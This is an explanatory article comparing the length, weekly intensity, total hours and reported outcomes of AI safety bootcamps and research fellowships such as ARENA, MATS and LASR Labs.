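# Program length and intensity in AI safety research fellowships

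## Program formats and how many hours they take

AI safety is the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, whether through misuse or by acting in ways their developers never intended. Many people who want to work on it trained for something else. LASR Labs, a research program in London, has taken undergraduates, engineers with ten years at Google, and chemistry and physics PhDs who had never done AI safety research. Nonprofits and AI companies run training programs for such people that last from two weeks to about half a year. Some programs take up the whole working week, and others take little more than Saturdays.

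Most programs have one of two formats. A bootcamp is a full-time program of a few weeks that teaches a set curriculum and usually ends with a short capstone project. In a research fellowship, participants spend most of their time on a research project under a mentor or supervisor. Some people do a bootcamp and then a fellowship. ARENA, a London bootcamp, lists alumni who went on to fellowships at MATS and LASR Labs, and others who took engineering jobs at the UK AI Security Institute. Other programs offer a curriculum or a research project part-time, so that people can do it alongside a job or studies.

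In TARA's *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline*, the organizers of a part-time course in Sydney and Melbourne describe a gap in the middle of this route. Discussion courses introduce the ideas to large numbers of people, while fellowships such as MATS, as the organizers see it, want people who already have hands-on technical skill. Their course teaches what lies in between. (MATS describes its own bar differently: MATS invites technical researchers with no machine learning experience, provided they can show strong reasoning and research potential.)

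### Length, intensity and total hours

Program announcements tend to lead with the calendar: a 13-week fellowship, a 14-week course. That number alone leaves out how much work a participant does, so it helps to keep three quantities apart. Length is the calendar time from a program's first day to its last, leaving out any extension, which is a further funded period in which selected fellows continue after the main program. Intensity is the number of hours per week a program asks of its participants. Total hours combine the two:

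total hours = length in weeks × hours per week

Length and intensity matter separately because some things, such as mentor meetings, scale with only one of them. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* tells fellows to expect at least one hour a week with their mentor, which adds up to at least twelve hours over twelve weeks. MATS occasionally lets a strong candidate with other duties work 20 hours a week instead of 40. If the weekly meeting stays in place, that person gets the same mentor time with half the working hours. Fitting the same work into six weeks at double the intensity would keep total working hours the same but halve the number of meetings.

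### The main programs

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, teaches the machine learning engineering that technical safety work requires. Its ninth round ran in London from 5 October to 6 November 2026, with about 30 places. An optional first week covers neural network fundamentals. The next three weeks cover transformers and interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), reinforcement learning, and evaluating models, with a week for each. The final week is a capstone. On most early days, participants program in pairs, working through set exercises. A shorter bootcamp, OAISI's *Alignment Research Bootcamp Oxford*, ran for two weeks in the summer of 2025 and used some of ARENA's material.

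MATS (Machine Alignment Transparency and Security) is a research fellowship based in Berkeley and London. MATS's *Summer 2026* lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors for that round, the most in the program's history. MATS's *Autumn 2026* lists a 10-week main program, from 28 September to 4 December. The next round's main program lasts 12 weeks, from 19 January to 10 April 2027, at 40 hours a week. Fellows can then apply for an extension of 6 or 12 months, and in recent cohorts MATS accepted about 80% of those who applied.

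LASR Labs centers on writing one academic-style paper in a team of three or four. Its next round is full-time and in person, and lasts 13 weeks, from 11 January to 9 April 2027. Participants spend the first week assessing possible projects and the other twelve researching and writing.

Other fellowships run at almost the same time, so an applicant with offers from several of them would have to pick one. ERA runs a 10-week fellowship in Cambridge from 18 January to 26 March 2027. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*, for people working on AI governance and policy, runs from 18 January to 9 April.

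Two programs are longer. The AI company Anthropic pays fellows to do research on safety and other subjects. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), a notice to engineering students, lists a four-month program for the next cohort, with an expected start in January 2027. Anthropic planned six months for the first cohort and asked those fellows to work 40 hours a week. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship*, held in person at a research center in Berkeley, is for technical and governance researchers, and Constellation says it lasts five months.

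The remaining three programs are part-time. SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, pairs mentees with mentors online for three months. Its spring 2026 round ran from 16 February to 16 May and offered more than 130 projects. According to SPAR's *Research program for AI risks*, mentees choose to work 5 to 20 hours a week. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* lists a later round, also remote, part-time and three months long, with applications due by 18 August 2026.

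AI Safety Camp is also online, but people join a team with a project lead instead of working with an individual mentor. For its *11th edition*, with projects running from 12 January to 19 April 2026, it asked every collaborator to work 10 hours a week. When inviting proposals, it told project leads that they would have to work at least as many hours.

The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA) teaches parts of ARENA's curriculum on Saturdays in cities across Asia and the Pacific. The course lasts 14 weeks and ends with a project. TARA scheduled its first round of 2026 for 7 March to 13 June.

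### What the hours come to

The table goes from the fewest total hours to the most, placing SPAR by the bottom of its range.

| Program | Dates | Length | Hours per week | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPAR, spring 2026 | 16 Feb to 16 May 2026 | 13 weeks | 5 to 20 | 65 to 260 |
| AI Safety Camp, 11th edition | 12 Jan to 19 Apr 2026 | 14 weeks | 10 | 140 |
| TARA, first round of 2026 | 7 Mar to 13 Jun 2026 | 14 weeks | about 10 | about 140 |
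| ARENA 9.0 | 5 Oct to 6 Nov 2026 | 5 weeks | 40 (assumed) | 200 |
| MATS, autumn 2026 | 28 Sep to 4 Dec 2026 | 10 weeks | 40 | 400 |
| MATS, winter 2027 | 19 Jan to 10 Apr 2027 | 12 weeks | 40 | 480 |
| LASR Labs, winter 2027 | 11 Jan to 9 Apr 2027 | 13 weeks | 40 (assumed) | 520 |
| Anthropic Fellows | from Jan 2027 | 4 months | 40 (as for the first cohort) | about 690 |
| Astra | latest dated cohort began 5 Jan 2026 | 5 months | 40 (assumed) | about 870 |

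ARENA, LASR Labs and Astra describe themselves as full-time without giving weekly hours, so the table counts them as 40 hours a week. It counts a month as 52/12 (about 4.33) weeks and deducts no time for holidays. ARENA's figure includes the optional week (it is 160 hours without it) and excludes about 8 hours of preparatory reading and exercises. AI Safety Camp's figure covers only the project period, not the opening weekend or the closing presentations.

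Constellation advertises Astra as a five-month program, but its calendar for the January 2026 cohort lists an end date of 31 March, followed by an extension to the end of June. By the definition used here, which excludes extensions, that cohort's program lasted about 12 weeks and 490 hours, similar to MATS. With the extension, it comes to about 25 weeks and 1,010 hours. The table uses the advertised five months, which matches neither figure.

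TARA takes an estimated 143 hours, plus any time participants spend at home on their projects. Its fourteen Saturday sessions run from 9:30 to 5:00, which makes 105 hours, including lunch. Participants in the 2025 course reported studying at home for an average of 3 hours 25 minutes a week outside the three project weeks, which adds about 38 hours over the other eleven weeks. As a rough check, Kyriacos asked funders in *Help launch the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA)* to back a 13-week course at 10 to 15 hours a week, or 130 to 195 hours in total. The estimate is near the bottom of that range.

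A program's length is a poor guide to how many hours it takes. LASR Labs and AI Safety Camp differ by one week in length but by 380 hours in total. A SPAR mentee who gives five hours a week works an eighth as many hours as a LASR participant over the same 13 weeks. ARENA lasts five weeks but takes more hours than the 14-week TARA, even for someone who skips ARENA's optional week. Part-time participants can also work many hours. A SPAR mentee who gives 20 hours a week works 260 hours in total, more than an ARENA participant.

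The total also combines different kinds of hours. Of ARENA's 200 hours, about 40 go to the capstone and the rest to a curriculum. AI Safety Camp spends nearly all of its 140 hours on one project, so its participants have over three times as long for research as ARENA's do, even though the program has fewer hours overall. The twelve project weeks at LASR Labs total 480 hours.

The amount of curriculum covered per hour also varies between programs. TARA's organizers cover roughly one ARENA day per week and estimate that the full ARENA curriculum would take them 25 weeks. Including home study, a TARA teaching week takes about 11 hours, while the table assumes 8 hours for an ARENA day. ARENA's days may run longer than eight hours, the same exercises may take longer when sessions are a week apart, or TARA's opening lecture may account for some of the difference. The published figures don't show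 which explanation is right.

These are the hours that programs ask for, or in TARA's case the hours offered plus average home study. Individual participants may do fewer. TARA required attendance at only 10 of the 14 Saturdays, so someone could complete the 2025 course by attending 75 hours of sessions instead of 105.

### Four positions on length

Behind these formats are four views about how people should spend their training time:

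- A full-time bootcamp of a few weeks is enough to teach the engineering skills, after which people should move on to research or a job.
- A full-time fellowship of ten to thirteen weeks gives people time to take one project from a question to a paper or something close to it.
- Good research takes longer than that, and fellows need five months or more.
- A part-time program spread over months reaches capable people who can't leave a job, a degree or a family, and gives them time to absorb what they learn.

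Few organizations hold only one of these views. MATS runs a 10-to-12-week program and funds extensions of up to a year. TARA's organizers say they don't intend to replace residential programs. Anthropic's four-month program is longer than the usual fellowship but shorter than the five-month ones.

The programs' results don't show which length works best, because the programs admit different people, have different aims, and mostly evaluate themselves. ARENA sets applicants a coding test and an interview, while TARA chose its first 21 participants from 46 applicants on their written applications alone. SPAR's *Advice for applying* reports 249 applications for one project in autumn 2025. People who get through a hard selection might have found work in AI safety anyway, so a job placement rate can't show how much a program helped them. LASR Labs looks for people who want to join a technical safety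 team within a year, while TARA recruits people who can't put their jobs or degrees on hold, so a lower placement rate at TARA would be unsurprising even if the teaching were equally good. The programs also define success differently. Constellation reports that over 80% of Astra's first cohort now work full-time in AI safety roles, and LASR Labs reports that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security, but neither gives a cohort size. For TARA, *Zac Broeren's Quick takes* counts anyone who secured a fellowship or a safety role within a year and reports 60%, which is 9 of the 15 graduates the organizers tracked. Nineteen people finished that course, so the true share is between 47% and 68%, depending on what happened to the other four. Because a place at LASR Labs counts as a success for TARA, the same person can later be included in LASR's 90%.

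## The case for full-time bootcamps of a few weeks

A bootcamp can be short because it teaches material that is already well understood. Nobody can predict how long a new research question will take to answer, but engineers have built transformers (the kind of neural network behind today's language models) many times, so a good teacher can break the job into exercises that take minutes or hours each. The Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB), which the AI safety research group Redwood Research first held in Berkeley in January 2022, used exercises of this kind. In Redwood's *Apply to the second ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB 2) in Berkeley*, Buck Shlegeris argues that people learn much faster by implementing small things in a planned order than by reading papers or trying to replicate entire papers, because they find out sooner whether they've got something right.

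People who study alone can also lose a day to a mistake that someone else would spot in a minute. At a bootcamp they usually program in pairs, and teaching assistants help when both partners are stuck. ARENA's participants can call one over through Slack. In *Deco's Quick takes*, Deco describes being the slower partner at a bootcamp in Oxford and estimates that having someone explain unfamiliar concepts was worth twice as much as struggling alone.

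Many people also can't get away for more than a few weeks. ARBOx, a two-week bootcamp in Oxford, fits between New Year and the start of the university's term, as one of its organizers points out in a reply to the essay *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*. The first MLAB lasted three weeks, and *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley* (2021) said that people who had to return to school or work could leave after the first part.

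Five weeks away is harder to arrange. After ARENA's fourth round, in autumn 2024, several participants told it that they had had too little notice to take five weeks' leave easily. ARENA now gives about six weeks' notice. Even so, 26 of the 133 people it selected for its next four rounds didn't attend, for reasons that included visa problems, deferrals and a job offer.

### ARENA 8.0, week by week

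ARENA held its eighth round from 25 May to 26 June 2026 at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), an office where many safety researchers work. Of 571 applicants, 27 started and 26 finished. Few were beginners. Twelve held or were pursuing doctorates, and eight came from AI safety work or fellowships. Only one was working as a software engineer.

ARENA's day runs from 10 a.m. to 6 p.m. It starts with a lecture, and participants spend most of the remaining time on coding exercises in pairs. At the end of the day they fill in a two-minute form, which ARENA uses to match them with partners they work well with. *A Proposal for a Better ARENA* puts the actual work at 5.5 to 6.5 hours a day. At that rate, five weeks on site, or 200 hours, would include about 140 to 160 hours of study.

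The optional first week covered the basics of how neural networks learn and how to build them in PyTorch, a standard software library. All but two people attended. In the second week they built transformers and practiced interpretability techniques. Nine of the 26 named this their favorite part of the curriculum, more than chose any other. Several also found it the most intense, and some said they and others had got through only about half the intended material.

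The third week covered reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results. Participants implemented two standard algorithms, DQN and PPO, and studied how developers use human feedback to train language models. In the fourth week they designed evaluations, including tests for dangerous capabilities, and built AI agents. Some participants thought these exercises were less polished than the earlier ones and wanted clearer guidance on what makes a good evaluation.

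Participants spent the last week on the capstone, two careers talks and conversations with alumni who work in AI safety. ARENA also ran a hackathon during the round, so participants had a second chance to try a small project of their own.

### What participants gained

ARENA asked all 26 people to rate themselves out of 10 on whole subjects and on specific tasks within them, before the first day and again on the last.

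| Subject | Before | After | Task within it | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 3.7 | 6.4 | Identifying a circuit (the parts of a model behind one behavior) | 4.3 | 7.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.0 | 6.0 | Building a DQN agent | 3.3 | 7.9 |
| Evaluations | 3.7 | 7.3 | Designing an evaluation | 5.0 | 8.1 |

Confidence in the fundamentals rose from 5.7 to 8.0, and in PyTorch from 4.3 to 7.0. In interpretability and reinforcement learning, people's confidence rose more for the specific task than for the subject as a whole. This would be expected after a week of exercises, since someone can learn to build a particular agent and still know that they haven't learned most of the field.

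The subject ratings had risen by similar amounts, between 2.4 and 3.6 points, in ARENA 5.0, ARENA 6.0 and ARENA 7.0, so the result doesn't depend on one unusually good cohort. But participants assessed their own gains, and ARENA published no test scores to compare them with. People can misjudge where they started. In the eighth round, most thought in hindsight that their first ratings had been about right, but a sizeable minority thought they had rated themselves too low, which would exaggerate their gains. Some people in the sixth round thought they had rated themselves too high at first, because they hadn't realized how much they didn't know, and that their real progress was larger than their ratings showed.

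The ratings also can't show that five weeks is the right length. All four of these rounds lasted five weeks, so there is no shorter or longer version of ARENA to compare them with. ARENA did not survey similar people who didn't attend, either.

It is even harder to tell whether bootcamps get people into jobs. When ARENA 8.0 ended, six participants had full-time safety jobs lined up, but all six had received their offers before it began. Six more were in hiring processes, two of which had come about through ARENA. The evidence from MLAB is stronger. Redwood Research hired three of the 28 participants in MLAB's first round and made an offer to a fourth. About two-thirds of the 28 were students who couldn't take a job right away, so Redwood made offers to four of the roughly nine people who were available. But Redwood had also watched them work for three weeks, so the bootcamp may have helped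 it decide whom to hire as much as it taught participants machine learning.

The closest thing to a comparison group is in an unpublished ARENA analysis of applicants near the cutoff. James Hindmarch, ARENA's program lead, says in a reply to *A Proposal for a Better ARENA* that ARENA found attending made a difference to what these applicants did next. He concedes that the credential alone could explain the difference.

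### The estimate that self-study would take 9.6 weeks

ARENA also asked participants in its eighth round how long they would have needed to reach the same level alone. Their average answers were 2.6 weeks for the fundamentals, 2.4 for transformers and interpretability, 3.3 for reinforcement learning and 1.3 for evaluations. ARENA's summary gives the total as 9.6 weeks and the length of the taught program as five weeks. By these estimates, the bootcamp is 1.9 times as fast as self-study.

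Nobody estimated how long the capstone would take by self-study, though, so the fair comparison is with the four taught weeks. (ARENA itself gave the taught program as four weeks in its reports on the previous three rounds.) On that basis, the bootcamp is 2.4 times as fast as self-study and saves 5.6 weeks, mostly in the first three subjects. For evaluations, it saves 0.3 weeks, or a day and a half, and ARENA accepts that people could have learned much of this material by themselves.

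The figure is a guess that participants made on the last day of a program they rated 8.8 out of 10 for enjoyment. None of them had tried the alternative for the whole curriculum. It's also unclear whether they meant full-time weeks, and someone who pictured studying in the evenings would estimate more weeks for the same hours of work.

One participant questioned the importance of speed and said ARENA's main benefit was that "it provided the structure and motivation for it to actually happen". A participant in ARENA 5.0 had tried the material at home beforehand and was losing momentum after a week. Hindmarch likewise says that people generally struggle to get through it on their own. Someone who would have given up would never have learned the material without ARENA, so the benefit to them can't be expressed as a ratio of learning times. But if structure is most of the benefit, TARA's Saturday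 sessions could provide it too.

### Why ARENA has stayed at five weeks

ARENA lasted four weeks until the autumn of 2024, when ARENA 4.0 added a week on evaluations. The table gives the average self-study estimates since then, in weeks, and the number of people who thought the program was too short or too long.

| Round | People | Fundamentals | Interpretability | Reinforcement learning | Evaluations | Total | Too short | Too long |
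|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0, autumn 2024 | 33 | 2.3 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 10.8 | no figure | no figure |
| 5.0, spring 2025 | 28 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 9.3 | 2 | 2 |
| 6.0, autumn 2025 | 27 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 1.5 | 10.8 | 8 | 1 |
| 7.0, winter 2026 | 29 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 9.4 | 5 | 1 |
| 8.0, summer 2026 | 26 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 9.6 | 6 | 0 |

ARENA gives a total of 10.2 weeks for the 2024 round, although its four estimates add up to 10.8. The totals are steady across rounds, but the individual estimates vary. Between the seventh and eighth rounds, the estimate for the fundamentals rose by a week and the estimate for interpretability fell by almost a week. The eighth cohort rated itself lower on the fundamentals at the start, which may explain the rise. The interpretability estimate may have fallen partly because some people reached little of the new material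 that week.

Over the last four rounds, 21 of 110 people wanted a longer program and 4 wanted a shorter one. The rest, including 20 of the 26 in the eighth round, called it "just right". The reasons for wanting more time varied by round. In the sixth, people asked for two weeks of interpretability and a longer capstone. In the seventh, they mostly felt there was more they would have enjoyed learning. In the eighth, they mainly complained about the pace and wanted time to review the material, organize what they had learned, and catch up if they fell behind. About ten of the 26 criticized the morning lectures, most often for being rushed, though about as many praised them.

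Participants leave exercises unfinished partly by design. According to *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, many of ARENA's notebooks (the documents that hold the exercises) deliberately contain far more than a day's work, and ARENA advises people to skip some exercises or look at the solutions. The essay's author saw two of the five large interpretability notebooks as a participant and could still help others with the rest as a teaching assistant. Redwood Research took the same approach with MLAB, warning applicants that not everyone would finish and saying it would rather people understood the material deeply than completed it. A certificate from such a program therefore doesn't mean that its holder worked through the whole curriculum.

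After the sixth round, almost a third of participants called the program too short, though most were content. ARENA considered changing the length but decided to stay at five weeks for the time being. It didn't explain why, but its stated priorities suggest a reason. Since the fifth round, it has preferred to put effort into helping people who study its materials elsewhere rather than into small improvements in London. The remedies it proposed after the eighth round, such as bookable one-to-one sessions with teaching assistants and afternoon drop-ins on the hardest days, wouldn't lengthen the program.

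Participants' opinions on the length are biased because they came only from people who could spare five weeks. People who thought five weeks was too long probably did not apply.

### Bootcamps of one to three weeks

A shorter program doesn't always involve less work. At MLAB, participants programmed in pairs for about eight hours a day, five or six days a week, plus lectures and reading. Over three weeks, that comes to 120 to 144 hours, not counting the lectures and reading, which is roughly what ARENA's participants do in four or five weeks. Redwood Research told people not to take on anything else at the same time.

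ARBOx does cut content. OAISI (2026) announced its fourth round for 28 June to 10 July. In the second round, participants spent a day each on image-recognition networks and transformers, three on interpretability, two on reinforcement learning and the last three on a project. There was no week on evaluations. *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, written by someone who has also taught at ARBOx, recommends it over ARENA because it delivers a high share of the value in 40% of the time. Four ARBOx alumni have gone on to fellowships at Anthropic, LASR Labs and MATS, though the proposal adds, as a hunch, that those four had a very good chance of getting in anyway.

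The ARBOx organizer who replied agrees that many participants get more than 40% of ARENA's value from ARBOx's two weeks. Of 19 people who answered the second round's survey, 14 were happy with its length, 5 wanted it longer and none wanted it shorter. But the organizer adds that value per week matters mainly to people with limited time, and that someone with five free weeks would probably learn more by spending them all at ARENA than by doing ARBOx and finding another use for the other three. That seems right, unless the person already has a good project waiting. After the Oxford bootcamp, Deco spent another four weeks on ARENA's fundamentals at a slower pace.

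CAMBRIA, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, teaches a version of ARENA's curriculum in three weeks. In *CAMBRIA's 1st edition*, one of the program's first 20 participants recommends it wholeheartedly and praises the teaching assistants, but found it easy to get lost in implementation details and lose sight of the larger picture. The participant also wanted recap sessions and thought the capstone "a bit too compressed". This is one person's account, but the complaint resembles the one from ARENA 8.0, which ran two weeks longer.

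A bootcamp of about a week needs a different aim. ML4Good runs eight-day residential camps for about 20 people, with separate tracks for technical work and for governance and strategy. Carolina Oliveira, then at ML4Good, told Gergő Gaspar in an interview that its founder had tried hackathons, online courses and talks, and concluded that a bootcamp persuaded the most people per euro to work on AI safety full-time. Applicants agree to do 10 to 20 hours of preparation, and the selectors care more about their motivation and plans than their technical background. ML4Good (2026) describes the camps as a way to speed up someone's next step toward a fellowship, a job or a project. In *Experience report*, a project manager with no machine learning background describes applying to the governance camp in Lyon largely to find out whether the arguments about AI risk held up in discussion with people who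 take them seriously. Eight days may well be enough time to test the arguments in this way.

These bootcamps are also cheap. Oliveira put the average cost at about €30,000 a camp, or €1,500 a person. A reader of the ARENA 4.0 report cited a public grant of £245,895 for that round, which comes to about £7,450 for each of the 33 participants. ARENA covered travel and accommodation but paid no stipends.

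### What a one-week capstone can produce

ARENA intends the capstone to consolidate what people have learned, let them explore one area more deeply and give them some experience of real research. After the 2024 round, it called two projects particularly impressive and thought many of the projects could become publications. Publication would take further work, and ARENA said it wanted to offer feedback, encourage write-ups and help people find collaborators. So in a week people can produce a promising first result and find out whether they enjoy this kind of work.

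ARENA's capstone lasts one week, so if the first experiment fails, there may be no time to run a second, let alone to change the question. Five days at six hours a day is 30 hours, and careers events take up some of that time. A commenter on *A Proposal for a Better ARENA* thinks that one-week projects need to be very specific, with concrete goals and about 20 to 30 hours of work, and that a week is enough for quick initial explorations but not much else. Participants seem to see the capstone as a minor part of ARENA's value to them. When asked for their most valuable gain, 1 of 23 respondents mentioned it in the fifth round, 3 of 26 in the sixth and 2 of 29 in the seventh.

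*A Proposal for a Better ARENA* suggests replacing ARENA's exercises with four one-week research sprints, after an optional week on research tools. Participants would need to be familiar with ARENA's current material before they start. The essay, by a former participant, argues that the exercises teach the wrong thing because they are small and self-contained, with one correct answer and ready-made tests, whereas researchers have to decide for themselves what to try and how to set it up. Another former participant agrees that solving the exercises hadn't led to better research. This person valued the confidence and friendships more, and thought that most of the really valuable material would fit into a single week.

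Hindmarch expects that four weeks of sprints would be more effective for people who had already mastered the material. He doubts that many would master it on their own, and notes that plenty of programs already offer research while few teach the skills. The ARBOx organizer would like to see sprints as a next step after a bootcamp. The critics have shown that exercises don't teach people to choose a good question, but not that people could do well in the sprints without the exercises.

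AI coding tools may change the argument. The former participant who would keep only a week's worth of material says these tools can now handle many of the details that fill the notebooks. CAMBRIA's participants did almost all of their exercises without AI but could use it freely for the capstone. Its reviewer found this refreshing and said it gave a stronger sense of ownership over the code. At ARENA 8.0, working with AI coding agents was among the topics participants most often asked to have added.

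## The case for full-time fellowships of ten to thirteen weeks

A full-time fellowship of ten to thirteen weeks gives a participant 400 to 520 hours, compared with about 30 in an ARENA capstone. That is enough time to change course after a failed first experiment and still produce some results. The case for this length is that a newcomer with a mentor's help needs at least about three months to take one set of experiments from a question to results. Participants and mentors may also be unable to spare much more time than that. A student can fit the fellowship into a summer, an employee can ask for it as leave, and a senior researcher can promise a few hours a week without committing the whole year.

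### How LASR Labs and MATS use the weeks

LASR Labs participants spend the first week assessing a handful of projects, asking how each would reduce the danger from AI. LASR Labs warns applicants that equally well-executed projects can differ enormously in how much they matter. At the end of the week, participants state their preferences, and LASR sorts them into teams, each with an experienced supervisor. Each team spends the other twelve weeks on a paper, which it submits to a conference or workshop or posts online as a preprint.

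LASR can finish much more because its participants work in teams. Three or four people working 480 hours each put 1,440 to 1,920 hours into one paper, which would take one person 36 to 48 weeks at 40 hours a week. Four people don't get four times as much done as one, since they have to coordinate and some steps have to wait for others. Still, LASR's papers don't show that one person can finish a paper in thirteen weeks.

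Most MATS fellows have their own projects. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, describes a cohort of 63 fellows who worked in Berkeley for ten weeks, from 8 January to 15 March 2024. Mentors most often shaped a fellow's project without dictating it, though some assigned a topic or offered a list of topics. Fellows reported a median of two hours and an average of three hours of contact with a mentor each week.

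Halfway through, each fellow submitted a research plan. It had to name a danger from AI, explain how the research would reduce it, and set out a project with specific steps. In the last week, fellows gave ten-minute talks at a two-day symposium. MATS still uses these two milestones, although MATS (2026) lists a poster instead of a talk for summer 2026 fellows.

Other activities also took time. That winter MATS held 12 guest seminars, several workshops and seven weekly discussions of AI safety strategy. One fellow said a discussion and its reading took about half a day, which became much harder to spare as deadlines approached. At that rate, someone who attended all seven would have spent about 28 of their 400 hours on them. The median fellow went to four, and 57% wanted fewer. MATS decided to make the discussions opt-in.

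### Choosing a project that can end on time

A fixed end date rules out some questions. A team that has to submit a paper in week 13 needs to learn early whether its idea works, so it will favor experiments it can run on existing models with existing tools. For example, it could test whether a monitor catches a model that is hiding its reasoning, but not whether the monitor will still work on models two generations later. The team is also better off with a question for which a negative result would be worth writing up, because it may not have time to start again.

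Mentors can save time by preparing research questions in advance. According to MATS, one group of Anthropic mentors in the autumn 2026 program pitched projects at the start, gave fellows about a week to try them out, and assigned them in the second week, so choosing took about a tenth of a ten-week program. Another group, working on benchmarks for defensive cybersecurity, told applicants that mentors would set the direction and leave the tactics to fellows.

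The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda had his fellows start their projects before the main program began. In late 2023 he trained 30 people remotely for five weeks, and they spent the last two weeks working in pairs on a short research project. He chose 10 of them for the main program, largely based on how those projects went, and they continued the same work in Berkeley.

A deadline may also discourage people from changing projects. MATS's main program lasted eight weeks in summer 2023, and more fellows named their publication record as an obstacle to a safety career at the end than at the beginning. After the ten-week program that winter, fewer did. Rocket and colleagues suggest that the winter fellows chose publishable projects more deliberately, while the summer fellows had changed direction repeatedly or done work they couldn't publish. The two extra weeks could also explain the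 difference, as could the change in fellows and mentors.

Settling on an idea early also has a drawback, because a fellow who abandons two weak ideas may learn more about choosing a question than one who takes the first acceptable idea through to a paper.

### What fellows had produced by the end

LASR Labs has the clearest publication record. It reports that four of its five groups in 2023 had papers accepted at NeurIPS workshops or at ICLR. NeurIPS and ICLR are two of the main machine learning conferences, and their workshops are smaller events that generally take shorter or more preliminary papers. In 2024, NeurIPS workshops accepted all five of LASR's papers. For the spring 2025 cohort, LASR reports that NeurIPS accepted half of the papers and chose one for an oral presentation. LASR most recently reported three papers in the main NeurIPS 2025 conference. If all three came from the spring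 cohort, that cohort produced six papers.

Paper acceptances are better evidence than participants' self-ratings because outside reviewers decide them. But reviewers decide months after a program ends, and authors can keep working in the meantime. The NeurIPS submission deadline in 2024 was 22 May. LASR's next round ends on 9 April, so if the 2027 deadline falls on a similar date, LASR's teams will have about six more weeks to improve a paper. LASR's acceptance rates therefore measure thirteen weeks of full-time work plus any work the authors did afterwards.

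By the last day of the winter 2023-24 MATS program, fellows had finished a plan and a talk. MATS alumni graded the plans, and the median score was 76 out of 100. MATS had modeled the assignment on the application form of the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker, so that fellows could reuse their plans to apply for money to continue. Of the 42 who applied, 30 got funding. Many fellows were therefore able to test a research direction and write a proposal that a funder would pay for in ten weeks.

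Mentors predicted that 43 of the 56 fellows they assessed could publish a first-author paper at a top conference within a year if they wanted to. But when the program ended, over 60% of fellows still saw their publication record as an obstacle. Far fewer mentors than expected said that the program had advanced their own research agendas. Rocket and colleagues think first-time mentors had hoped for more progress than was possible in ten weeks.

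Fellows also rated their own skills out of 10 at the start and end. Their ratings rose by an average of 1.5 points for technical skill, 1.9 for knowledge of the field, 1.4 for research taste (roughly, judging which directions are worth pursuing) and 1.3 for explaining how their research would reduce risk. ARENA's participants reported larger gains in half the time, but the scales aren't comparable. On MATS's scales, a 10 for technical skill meant "world class" and a 10 for taste meant being ready to lead a research team.

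Later cohorts presented more work. MATS's *Summer 2025* lists 98 fellows in a ten-week program that closed with 10 talks and posters covering every fellow's project. For winter 2026, MATS (2026) counts 54 posters from 87 fellows. In one project, an AI agent competed in more than 30 hacking competitions and outperformed most human teams. In another, a survey of Americans found that 73% were concerned about AI. These are real findings, though a poster can present work that is not yet ready to publish as a paper.

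The best evidence on papers comes from MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, part of an analysis dated 10 May 2026. It counts the fellows who had published at least one paper since the program. MATS lists each person under the last phase they took part in, so the first four rows below cover only people who left after the main program. The final row covers the whole winter 2026 cohort.

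| Cohort | Fellows counted | With a publication | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023-24 | 26 | 14 | 54% |
| Summer 2024 | 42 | 26 | 62% |
| Winter 2024-25 | 27 | 19 | 70% |
| Summer 2025 | 21 | 10 | 48% |
| Winter 2026 | 87 | 12 | 14% |

The winter 2026 figure comes closest to showing output at the end of a main program. About six weeks after the symposium, one fellow in seven had a publication. MATS warns against comparing the cohorts directly, since the older ones have had up to two years longer to publish. The higher figures show that many people who leave after the main program eventually publish, but not how much of that work fits into ten or twelve weeks.

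These figures also can't be set against LASR's. LASR counts accepted papers per team, while MATS counts individuals with a publication of any kind.

### University terms, visas and mentors' time

MATS has scheduled its next summer program for 1 June to 20 August 2027, between academic years. Summer programs in other fields are similar in length. C-CAS's *SURF program wraps up for 2025* (2025) describes 24 students who spent 8 to 10 weeks in research labs and finished with presentations. Data Science for Social Good, which puts fellows in teams under full-time mentors, runs for ten weeks, according to DSSG's *Is the summer fellowship an in-person or a remote program?* (2026).

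This argument works only for summer cohorts. In MATS's winter 2023-24 cohort, 48% of fellows were studying for a degree, although the program ran from January to March, when most universities are teaching. LASR scheduled its summer 2026 round for 20 July to 16 October, which runs into the new academic year. Students in these cohorts still benefit from a short program, because they miss about one term instead of two.

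There is less evidence about people with jobs. When MATS asked alumni why they would have accepted a lower stipend, some said they'd had a job to go back to, so at least a few employees manage to get the time off. MATS will consider letting people with prior commitments arrive late or leave early. But several ARENA participants had trouble arranging even five weeks' leave at short notice, and three months must be harder.

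US visa rules have favored short programs. About half of MATS's fellows are international. In its review of the spring 2024 extension, MATS explained that the US typically limits noncitizens to visits of three months at a time, whereas people could get a visa for up to six months of independent research in London. A twelve-week program, at 84 days, fits within the US limit.

That limit matters less for a program that can sponsor visas. MATS now provides J-1 exchange visas for Berkeley, provided that holders take part full-time. LASR helps its participants get British visas through a similar exchange scheme. But the three-month limit is still a good reason for a smaller US program without a sponsor to stay short.

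Mentors' time is scarce as well. In the winter 2023-24 survey, 95% of mentors said that taking on one more fellow would have slowed their own projects. At the median of two hours a week, each fellow takes 20 hours of a mentor's time over ten weeks and would take 43 hours over five months. A mentor with four fellows would commit about 170 hours instead of 80, and some researchers who would accept the smaller commitment would presumably decline the larger one.

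### Three cohorts a year

A short program can also run more often. When raising money for 2026, Ryan Kidd of MATS said the organization was supporting 100 fellows twice a year. MATS wanted to expand its summer and winter programs to 120 fellows each and add a third program in the autumn, at $40,800 for each additional fellow. It then announced its first autumn cohort, part of a move to three fellowships a year "to expand capacity".

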